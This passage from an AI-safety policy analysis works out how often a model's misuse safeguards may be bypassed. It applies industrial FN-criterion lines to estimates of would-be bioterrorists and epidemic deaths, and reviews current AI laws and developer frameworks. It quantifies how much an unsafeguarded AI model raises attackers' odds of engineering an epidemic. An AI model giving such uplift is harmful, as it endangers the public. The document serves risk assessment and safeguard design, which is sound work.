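A cap on expected deaths is simple to use because it can be added up across models and hazards and put straight into the formula for b. But it relies on D, the average number of deaths per successful attack, and a few extreme outcomes can determine that average. If 99 successful attacks in 100 kill ten people each and the other starts an epidemic that kills a million, D is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the epidemic. An analyst who thinks the epidemic is half as likely would about halve D and double the allowed bypass probability,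 and there is no past case to check either estimate against.

A cap on the frequency of large events avoids much of this uncertainty. To apply the British criterion of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more, an analyst needs to know how often attacks would kill at least 50 people, but not how many they would kill on average. However, the criterion treats an attack that kills 50 people the same as one that kills 50 million. Extending it into a line, with lower permitted frequencies for higher death tolls, would distinguish between them, but the analyst would then have to estimate how often the larger attacks would occur, which is uncertain.

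The remaining option is to base the tolerable number of deaths on the model's benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators have done this systematically. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators are a partial exception. They calculated the benefit to society per death in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships.

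The same approach gives uncomfortable results for AI. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year and a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million. The revenue would then offset 1,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the people who might die would have received none of that money, and many would never have used the model. Revenue can also understate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. Caputo and colleagues want decision-makers to consider benefits but think researchers need to measure them better first. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty.

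Weighing costs against benefits is more useful once the toll is below a cap, as in the British rule that operators must keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable. If a better classifier would cut a model's toll from 20 expected deaths a year to 10, the reduction is worth $100 million a year at the same valuation of $10 million per life. The developer can compare that with the price of the classifier and the legitimate questions it would block. A mistake in this comparison could leave the toll at 20 instead of 10, but could not push it above the cap.

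### What laws and company policies say now

A number of deaths can define a catastrophe, as in "more than 50 deaths". Adding a frequency turns the definition into a limit on how often a catastrophe may happen, as in "more than 50 deaths no more than once in 5,000 years". Current AI laws and policies contain several definitions but appear to contain no numerical limits on frequency.

| Document | What counts as a catastrophe | How often it may happen |
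|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No figure |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers define their own levels of risk | Developers set their own criteria, in numbers or words |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |

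California's 50 is nearly the same as Britain's, but the statute has no figure corresponding to the 1 in 5,000. It requires the risk to be "material", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a risk of that size is. Large developers must publish a framework with their own thresholds. According to the committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, the bill prescribes no particular standards for managing the risk.

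Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act replaced New York's original definition with California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. This gives developers a reason not to publish a numerical limit. An attorney general can check a promise of no more than 20 expected deaths a year against the company's own estimates, but would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "low".

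The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to the procedure that nuclear and chemical regulators use. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, set criteria for acceptable risk, add a safety margin that allows for users getting around the safeguards, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They must also justify their criteria and give the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risk with and without their safeguards. That comparison would supply much of the input to the formula for b. However, the estimates can be as vague as "moderate", and the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable.

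Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. The Code uses a moving baseline on one point, because a developer need not follow its provisions against model theft if a more capable model is free to download.

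The company policies define the worst outcomes and then say in words how well safeguards must work. The threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is far above California's threshold for a catastrophe, so an attack that killed 200 people would meet only California's. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the new laws. The new document covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and OpenAI says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the level of assurance that would suffice is very unclear.

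Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies on regular risk reports, which so far have rated the chance of catastrophe in words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. Murray and colleagues group Google DeepMind's framework with Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies, saying that all three set thresholds for what models can do but not for the risk itself.

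### What stands in for a limit

In a review of the field, Ziosi and colleagues also found that aviation and nuclear regulators state how much harm is acceptable and how often, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds over a baseline. They found that developers often leave out safety margins and seldom explain how they combine separate risks into a judgement about the whole model.

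The practice is reasonable because a developer can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work but must largely guess how many people would misuse that help. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Acting on a measurable sign of danger is better than waiting for a reliable estimate of deaths, which may never be available.

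The same capability can carry very different risks depending on the number of attackers. If a model triples an attacker's chance of success, the extra deaths are 100 times higher with 1,000 attackers a year than with 10, yet a capability test gives the same result in both cases. A capability threshold may be enough to decide that a model needs safeguards, but it can't determine whether those safeguards may fail 1 time in 20 or 1 time in 20,000, which is what T is meant to do. Developers who don't state a limit still accept some risk whenever they release a model, and outsiders cannot see how much.

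### Who should choose

Caputo and colleagues call the choice of risk levels an important political question, which governments have so far left to the companies. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, which is a strong qualification for setting a limit. But they also profit from a lenient limit, and they can change a limit they set for themselves. Anthropic, which calls its policy voluntary, put version 3.0 into effect on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. It publishes its earlier versions with the changes marked, and every revision may have been an improvement, but a rule that the company can rewrite every few weeks does not constrain it much.

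Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Governments answer to the people at risk, and their intelligence agencies know more than any developer about potential attackers. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. An AI regulator would need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates and might have to produce its own. An epidemic can also start anywhere and cross borders, so a limit chosen in Washington would determine how much risk people in Lagos have to bear. Aviation authorities have largely avoided this problem.

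The public could take part more directly. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected or studying which risks they already accept. Surveys could show whether people care more about one large disaster than about many small ones, although few respondents have a considered view on whether T should be 1 or 100. Britain's Canvey Island decision is a workable precedent. Analysts estimated the danger, and ministers decided whether it was tolerable.

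### How far the industrial limits carry over

No legislature has decided how many deaths to tolerate from AI, so the obvious substitute is a limit borrowed from industry. Elected governments approved some of those limits long before AI companies had a stake in them, so they are hard to dismiss as self-serving. But industrial limits fit AI badly in several ways.

Regulators can count the people who live near a chemical plant, but nearly anyone on Earth could be a victim of an attack planned with a chatbot's help. The British regulator considers a risk "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per year for any one person. That limit seems strict for people near a factory, but it would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year if applied to all 8 billion people. The same regulator's criterion for large accidents, extended to an attack that kills 10,000 people, would permit 0.01 expected deaths a year,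 which is lower by a factor of 800,000.

It is also unclear whether an AI model should be compared to a single site or a whole industry. The 1-in-5,000 criterion applies to one site, and Britain has about 1,400 major-hazard sites. If every site were exactly at the limit, an accident killing 50 or more people would happen about once every three and a half years. A developer could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people is more like an industry than a single plant, and so should get a correspondingly larger allowance. A regulator could reply that one failure in such a model affects every user at once.

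Industrial hazards are mostly accidents. Engineers can test a valve a thousand times and expect a similar result the next time, but attackers look for whatever the tests missed. A limit on deaths from an AI model almost exclusively covers deliberate attacks, so it depends most on the kind of estimate that the American nuclear regulator declined to make for sabotage.

The scale differs too. Regulators wrote these criteria for accidents that kill tens to thousands of people, and they disagree even at that scale. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Extending the British line to a million deaths gives 1 in 100 million per year, but no regulator chose that figure, and nobody could confirm from experience that a model meets it. Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths would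 in practice prohibit any model that could help start an epidemic, however good its safeguards. The industrial limits are therefore useful for comparison but have no authority over AI.

### The limits used from here on

The calculations below use four limits. Each applies to one model for one year and covers only the risk the model adds to a world with the internet but no AI. Two are illustrative caps of 100 and 1 expected deaths, set far apart to show how much the choice matters. No regulator has adopted either cap. The other two are the British criterion as it stands and the same criterion extended at slope −1, which limits attacks that kill N or more people to a yearly frequency of 0.01/N. If ten models have to share an allowance and attackers can try them all, each limit should be ten times lower.

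The table shows how often each limit would let the model cause an attack of a given size, if all its attacks were that size.

| Limit for one model | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expected deaths a year | Once a year | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 1 expected death a year | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in a million years |
| UK point | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
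| UK point, extended at slope −1 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in a million years | 1 in 100 million years |

The UK point is much stricter than either cap for attacks that kill 100 people, but it is the loosest of the four for attacks that kill a million, where it would permit 200 expected deaths a year.

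## Estimating how many people would attack

To turn any of these limits into a target for safeguards, a developer needs N, the number of attackers in a year. Developers can't look N up for attacks meant to start an epidemic, because no terrorist is known to have started one. The fullest public estimate, in Righetti's 2025 report, covers individuals and groups of up to five people who would engineer a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It excludes states, larger groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, chemical weapons, and diseases that do not spread from person to person, so it covers only part of N for all mass-casualty attacks.

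### Three counts with the same name

"The number of attackers" can mean three different things, and in Righetti's model the largest is about ten million times the smallest.

- Capable people could carry out such an attack if they wanted to. Righetti estimates that there are 89,000 of them now, and that there would be 981,000 if everyone had a strong AI model without safeguards.
- Attackers make a serious attempt in a given year, which Righetti takes to mean at least a month of effort. The report gives no total, but its own populations and rates multiply out to about 2.6 attackers a year now and 5.2 with the AI model.
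- Capable attackers are both able and trying. There would be about 0.008 a year now, or one every 130 years, and 0.057 a year with the AI model, or one every 18 years.

The calculation divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money to try. Righetti estimates that 1% of STEM graduates would succeed in the laboratory and that 26% of those would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. For 20 million STEM graduates, that gives 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 = 52,000 capable people. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, this group produces about 0.0016 capable attackers a year.

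| Group | People | Able to succeed | Capable people | Would try, per million a year | Attackers a year | Capable attackers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs, now | 150,000 | 13.4% | 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.0060 |
| STEM graduates, now | 20 million | 0.26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.0016 |
| Others, now | 200 million | 0.013% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| **Total, now** | | | **98,000** | | **2.6** | **0.008** |
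| Biology PhDs, with AI | 150,000 | 26.8% | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| STEM graduates, with AI | 20 million | 2.86% | 572,000 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.034 |
| Others, with AI | 200 million | 0.26% | 520,000 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.010 |
| **Total, with AI** | | | **1.13 million** | | **5.2** | **0.057** |

The totals for capable people differ a little from Righetti's 89,000 and 981,000, which come from simulations that draw each input from a range instead of using a single best guess.

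The formula for b multiplies N by a chance of success, so both must refer to the same group of people. With AI, about 1.1% of the 5.2 attackers are capable, which is 0.057 people. Righetti gives a capable attacker a 20% chance of starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, so the average chance across all attackers is about 0.22%. Multiplying 5.2 by 0.22% or 0.057 by 20% gives the same 1.1% chance of an epidemic each year. Multiplying the 981,000 capable people by 20% would predict 196,000 epidemics a year. Multiplying the 0.057 capable attackers by 0.22% would count the incapable attackers' failures twice and make the risk about 90 times too low.

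N here is the number of attackers, so Righetti's figures imply an N of 2.6 now. This estimate is uncertain because Righetti applies the rates of trying only to capable people, and extending them to everyone assumes that people who would fail are just as likely to try. Three-quarters of the 2.6 also come from the 200 million others, the group with the least evidence about intent. If their rate were 0.1 per million instead of 0.01, there would be about 21 attackers a year, but the number of capable attackers would rise by only 30%, because hardly anyone in this group could succeed. A large group of mostly incompetent attackers can therefore be less dangerous than a few experts.

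The AI model increases the number of capable people elevenfold but the yearly chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to attack. PhDs account for about three-quarters of capable attackers at present, but with AI, STEM graduates account for 60%.

Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is based on the history of natural epidemics. Most of the sources and forecasts Righetti compared put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

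Multiplying all the best guesses together gives about 28,000 deaths a year with AI, twice the 14,000 that Righetti reports. Righetti's figure is the median of the simulations, but a cap on expected deaths applies to the mean, so anyone who compares the median with such a cap will probably set the safeguard target too low.

### Mistakes in the published tables

One row in Righetti's summary tables is mislabelled as the percentage of people who "would still be caught or stopped", when its figures are the percentage who would get past the practical obstacles. Righetti calls these figures a success rate in the section that derives them, and the totals can only be reproduced by reading them that way. Taking the label literally would give 232,000 capable people now instead of 98,000, and 3.1 million with AI instead of 1.1 million.

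This success rate is also inconsistent for STEM graduates and others, at 33% in the executive summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in one passage of the text. The share of others who would succeed in the laboratory is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another. Using the higher table values, 33% and 0.1%, gives 152,000 capable people now. That is a difference of about half, which is small compared with the estimate's 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. The discrepancy in the rate of trying is larger.

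### Who could succeed

The sizes of the three groups are the most reliable part of the estimate, because the United States publishes detailed statistics on degrees. About 435,000 Americans a year earn a STEM bachelor's degree. Righetti multiplies this by 25 graduating years, which allows for smaller classes in the past and for fading skills, then by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million. The same method gives about 100,000 biology PhDs, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. One reviewer saw no reason to exclude people over 65, and another pointed out that attackers could borrow money. Both are right, but neither correction is likely to change the totals by a factor of ten.

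Experts disagree much more about how many of these people could do the laboratory work. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. In one earlier assessment, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, adjusted by Righetti for how quickly people give up, implies about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti settled on 1% and 20%, with 90% ranges of 0.1–4% and 5–50%.

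To estimate how often attackers would overcome the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at success rates in very different ventures, none of them a close match. Terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 recorded attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. Of 32 plots to kill an American president since the Second World War, two injured the target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded. Several reviewers pointed out that people who had already succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually competent or determined, so the failure rate of ordinary terrorists would overstate how often they fail. Righetti therefore raised this group's estimated chances of success, by judgement rather than by formula.

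A separate count by the biologist Kevin Esvelt gives a similar number of experts. He told the US Senate in 2022 that American universities award 125 doctorates in virology a year, about a third of the world total, and that at least four times as many people with related degrees have similar skills. By Righetti's account, Esvelt counted more than 500 such experts a year over 20 years. Scaled up to the world, that is about 30,000 people, which matches the number of biology PhDs who would succeed in the laboratory on Righetti's figures (20% of 150,000). The agreement is partly luck, because Esvelt defined experts more narrowly and assumed that everyone who met his definition already had the skills.

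### Who would try

Very few people want to kill at random on this scale, and those who do have easier ways to kill. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bombing can get it with much less work. An infectious disease could also kill their own supporters, which may be one reason why al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread. But lone attackers have fewer allies to protect. Some people with apocalyptic or misanthropic beliefs want mass death, and the novelty of an attack may attract people who want to shock. These arguments suggest that the radicalisation rate is low, but they are too imprecise to show whether it is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion.

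Righetti therefore estimated the rate in several ways. The table converts the main results to the same unit.

| Method | Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents, excluding toxins | 13 cases since 1993, about half by people with degrees | 0.01 |
| Past CBRN groups that might have chosen an epidemic | About 2.5 cases since 1970 | 0.002 |
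| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |
| Extremist beliefs | Estimated number of believers and the share who act | 0.0005 |
| Survey, on STEM graduates | Judgement of experts and forecasters | 0.1 |
| Survey, on biology PhDs | Judgement of experts and forecasters | 10 |

The first figure is 6.5 cases, half of the 13, divided by 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years. Many of the people in these cases may have had no interest in causing an epidemic, and many others with similar plans may never have been discovered. Righetti assumed that these two errors roughly cancel. The second figure relies on a database by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who judged from each group's history whether it would have tried to cause an epidemic if the technology had been available. Hadshar found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones.

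Presidential assassination is a useful comparison because it is also rare, ambitious and very specific. The report's appendix correctly gives its frequency as one plot per 400 million person-years. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that time is one per roughly 430 million. The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year, which overstates the rate by a factor of about 30.

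The estimate from beliefs starts with the share of American adults whose apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs could justify an epidemic. Righetti guessed that this share is between 0.05% and 0.5%, based on the sizes of online communities and search traffic. Perhaps 2–8% of these people endorse a violent version of their beliefs, though Righetti allows for up to four times that share for such extreme views. Judging by jihadist, far-right and environmental activism, between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 violent extremists act in a given year, and 10–50% of those would choose an epidemic. The middle estimate is one attempt every ten years in the United States. It could be too high because many people in online communities are joking, but it also leaves out anyone who kills without an ideology, and Righetti considers it more likely to be too low than too high.

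The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel on what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. The answers were far higher than any rate in the historical record, and two respondents put the rate at 1 in 1,000. Even the median answer for biology PhDs, 10 per million, implies 1.5 attempts a year by PhDs alone and a capable attacker about every five years. Righetti treated the survey as an upper limit, suspecting that some respondents had misread the question.

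Righetti's final rates are 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for others. It is unclear how they follow from the evidence. With the assassination figure corrected, no method based on records or beliefs gives a central estimate above 0.01, yet the rate for STEM graduates is three times that. Righetti also considered epidemic terrorism more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. Mass shootings average about 0.08 per million adults a year in the United States, so the rate for epidemic terrorism would be below 0.008. In the appendix, the average of the estimates from past incidents and beliefs is 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the final rate for STEM graduates.

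The appendix's rate, applied to all 220 million people in the model, gives 0.22 attackers a year instead of 2.6. The number of capable attackers falls about 80-fold because the model's rate for PhDs is 300 times the appendix's.

A higher rate for PhDs is plausible because they know that such weapons are possible, and people who expect to succeed have more reason to try. The FBI's suspect in the deadly letter attacks of 2001 in the United States was a microbiologist, Bruce Ivins, but one suspect is not enough to establish a tenfold difference. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. If PhDs tried only as often as STEM graduates, there would be about 70% fewer capable attackers today. With AI, the number would fall by only a fifth, because PhDs would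 be a much smaller share of the people who could succeed.

Without Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the rate of trying for everyone except PhDs, the number of capable attackers with AI would be 0.034 a year instead of 0.057. One reviewer considered raising the rates but decided that was too speculative, though the effect could be large because ability and willingness multiply. In Righetti's simulations, raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% alone leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their radicalisation rate to 1 per million alone leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes pushes it above 100,000. The doubling also depends on people expecting the model to help them. If a developer's safeguards have a good reputation, fewer people may try, which would reduce N as well as b.

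### What the public record misses

Records of past plots leave out many people who would count as attackers. Someone who works on a weapon for a month and gives up usually won't appear in a database. American state and local authorities do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped, and police may prefer to keep a foiled plot quiet.

Ricin, a poison, shows how large the gap could be. The public record contains about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. Multiplying the appendix's 1 in a billion by 30 gives the model's 0.03 per million, although Righetti does not derive the rate that way. But ricin does not spread from person to person, and someone who wants to poison one enemy does not need an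 epidemic. The experts' figure is also an impression that outsiders cannot check. Although it is good evidence that the public record is incomplete, it only weakly supports multiplying the recorded rate by 30 for epidemics.

The 13 recorded cases since 1993 come to about 0.4 a year, so if the full count, N, is 2.6 a year, five out of six attackers go unrecorded. That is easy to believe if "attacker" includes anyone who spends a month on the project, but harder if every attacker must be aiming for an epidemic, since most of the recorded cases, as one reviewer noted, did not involve attempts to kill 10,000 people.

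A long-run average can also be wrong for any particular year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no direct connection to a group. One widely reported attack with a biological weapon could inspire others in the same way. However, Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, although individuals may react differently. Intelligence agencies know of plots that the public does not, so they are probably the only bodies that could narrow the estimate much.

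### The check by experts and forecasters

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, to review the model in March and April 2025. The experts included specialists in terrorism, biosecurity and biostatistics, and Righetti chose them partly because their published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the forecasters. Righetti asked each reviewer to spend about five hours on the task, for $1,000 (experts) or $400 (forecasters). The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a 90% range for every input, saw the results those inputs implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

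Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The six experts thought AI would make far fewer people capable, 350,000 instead of 981,000. The superforecasters' range for the radicalisation rate of STEM graduates was about three times higher than Righetti's, which would mean roughly two attackers a year from this group instead of 0.6.

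This is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers could see Righetti's numbers when they chose their own, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen. The 68 participants in the larger Forecasting Research Institute survey answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. Their median for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, about 0.3%, was still close to Righetti's, even though it also included laboratory accidents. But their radicalisation rate for PhDs was more than 30 times higher than Righetti's. People can agree on the total risk while disagreeing enormously about N if their other estimates offset the difference, for example if those with a higher N think attackers are less competent, so agreement on the total is not much help to a developer who needs N itself.

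The eleven reviewers also disagreed more than the medians show. On several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so the true value must lie outside at least one of those ranges.

### Cyberattacks, where attackers are easier to count

Cyberattackers are far more numerous than would-be mass killers, and they leave more evidence. Ransomware victims notice the attack, and security companies track the groups responsible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses such data, past cases and expert review to model nine kinds of attack. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Since the same group may attack repeatedly, N here has to count attempts, so 100 groups that each attack 50 times a year give an N of 5,000.

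Even with good data on the present, it was unclear how AI would change the numbers. Nine security experts estimated the change for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Across the nine models, Murray and colleagues found that AI increased harm through all four factors and that none of them dominated. A fixed N is therefore as doubtful for cyberattacks as for epidemics, and perhaps more so, since a profitable attack gives other criminals a reason to copy it.

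For a period, individuals could do serious damage with computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine without help. Biology has had no such period. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. This suggests that individuals stopped mainly because they lost the ability rather than the desire. Halstead and Righetti expect many of them to take advantage if AI makes such attacks easy again.

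Attackers can put a new ability to use quickly. In April 2017, a group published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion. Those attackers were states, though, so the episode is weak evidence of how many individuals would have done the same. Even with this history, the 17 to 21 people who answered each round of a survey for the report disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable moderately skilled hackers are.

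Large numbers of people have never been able to start an engineered epidemic easily, so the lack of attacks so far does not show how many people would try if they could. Hardly anyone may want to start an epidemic, or those who want to may not know how. An AI model that makes such attacks easier would add few deaths in the first case, but in the second it would remove the main thing that has prevented them.

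## Calculating the allowed bypass probability

Righetti estimates that an unsafeguarded model that coached people through an attack would add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic and 12,000 to median expected deaths. Both figures already include how many people would try and how often they would succeed, so a developer can calculate a target from them without estimating the number of attackers separately. The allowed bypass probability, b, is the limit on deaths divided by the added deaths, or the limit on epidemic frequency divided by the added risk.

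### Caps on expected deaths

A cap of 100 expected deaths a year gives b = 100 / 12,000, which is 0.83%, or 1 in 120. A cap of 1 gives 0.0083%, or 1 in 12,000. Both targets are too lenient, because 12,000 is a difference between medians and the mean is higher.

Righetti's inputs imply about five attackers a year once such a model exists. At a bypass probability of 1 in 120, one of them would get the model's full help about every 23 years, and at 1 in 12,000, about every 2,300 years. Few of them would start an epidemic, because only about 1 attacker in 90 is capable of it. If attackers were more competent, the same caps would allow far fewer bypasses.

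### Caps on how often attacks happen

The British criterion for large accidents allows 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 per year. Dividing that by the model's added 0.009 gives b = 2.2%, or 1 in 45. This limit is looser than either cap on deaths because every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, but the criterion counts each one the same as an accident that kills 50.

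Even by the criterion's own standard, 2.2% is probably too high, because the 0.9 points leave out attacks that kill between 50 and 10,000 people. Righetti assumes that only a fifth of releases grow into an epidemic, so the unsafeguarded model would add 0.045 releases a year. If every release killed at least 50 people, b would have to be 0.0002 / 0.045, or 1 in 225. The right figure is between 1 in 45 and 1 in 225, depending on how many releases that don't grow into an epidemic would still kill at least 50 people.

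Ignoring the size of an attack matters more as models improve. Righetti also considers a model that could help people find more dangerous viruses. It raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but raises median expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000. The bypass probabilities allowed under the caps on deaths fall by a factor of about four, to 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. The British point changes only from 1 in 45 to 1 in 58, so a developer following it could use almost the same safeguards for a model that adds about four times as many deaths.

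Extending the point into a line with slope −1 corrects this. The line F = 0.01/N allows attacks that kill 10,000 or more people once in a million years, so b = 0.000001 / 0.009, or about 1 in 9,000. This limit is 200 times stricter than the one calculated from the point alone.

HSE made the same extension in since-withdrawn guidance for its inspectors and turned the line into a single limit of 75,000 expected deaths. This figure seems to be per million years, since the line adds up to 0.075 deaths a year if it stops at 1,000 deaths. Dividing 0.075 by the model's 12,000 gives a b of 1 in 160,000. HSE preferred to use expected deaths because recent research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents.

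### Where the line binds

The 1 in 9,000 figure is still too lenient. A criterion line applies at every death toll N, and epidemics larger than the model's minimum of 10,000 deaths have to meet lower limits. To check those limits, an analyst needs to know how often an epidemic would reach each size.

Righetti's 90% range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. The lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, is one simple curve with that range. Under it, half of epidemics kill more than a million people, and the average death toll is about 2.7 million, close to Righetti's 2.5 million. The table applies the extended British line to this curve.

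| Deaths, N | Share of epidemics at least this large | Added frequency without safeguards | Limit (0.01/N) | Allowed b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Nearly all | 1 in 111 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 1 in 117 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 85,500 |
| 1 million | 50% | 1 in 222 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| 3 million | 22% | 1 in 514 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 580,000 |
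| 10 million | 5% | 1 in 2,222 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 450,000 |
| 100 million | 0.05% | 1 in 222,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 45,000 |

The safeguards have to satisfy every row, so the strictest row sets the target. At 3 million deaths, b reaches its lowest value of 1 in 580,000, or 1.7 in a million. Between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, the limit falls tenfold while the frequency of epidemics hardly changes, so b falls quickly. Above a few million deaths, the frequency falls faster than the limit, so b rises again.

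Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a formula for this binding point. For a line C/N^α, they define the intolerability of an activity as

**v = the largest value, over all N, of F(N) × N^α / C**

An activity with v = 1 just touches the line. The unsafeguarded model has a v of about 580,000. If safeguards let through the same fraction b of attackers at every skill level, they multiply F by b at every N, so the largest allowed b is 1/v.

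The allowed bypass probability changes only modestly with the exact distribution of deaths. If the epidemics are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100,000 and 10 million deaths, with none outside that range, the probability is 1 in 720,000 instead of 1 in 580,000.

Dividing a criterion line among hazards can also make safeguards stricter than necessary. Evans and Høj describe two activities, one that kills 10 people every ten years and another that kills 100 every hundred years. Each exactly meets the line F = 1/N. A regulator who judged them together would double the allowance to 2/N, but their combined curve reaches only 55% of it because the two activities meet the line at different death tolls. Similarly, a developer could give half of its line to chemical attacks and half to epidemics, meet both halves exactly, and end up with much stricter safeguards than the whole line requires.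 Caps on expected deaths avoid this problem because two halves of a cap always add up to the whole.

### The Dutch line

The Dutch limit for a chemical plant is F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. At 10,000 deaths, it allows one event in 100 billion years, which limits the bypass probability b to 1 in 900 million. The limit is most restrictive at roughly 30 million deaths, where the allowed b is about 1 in 60 trillion.

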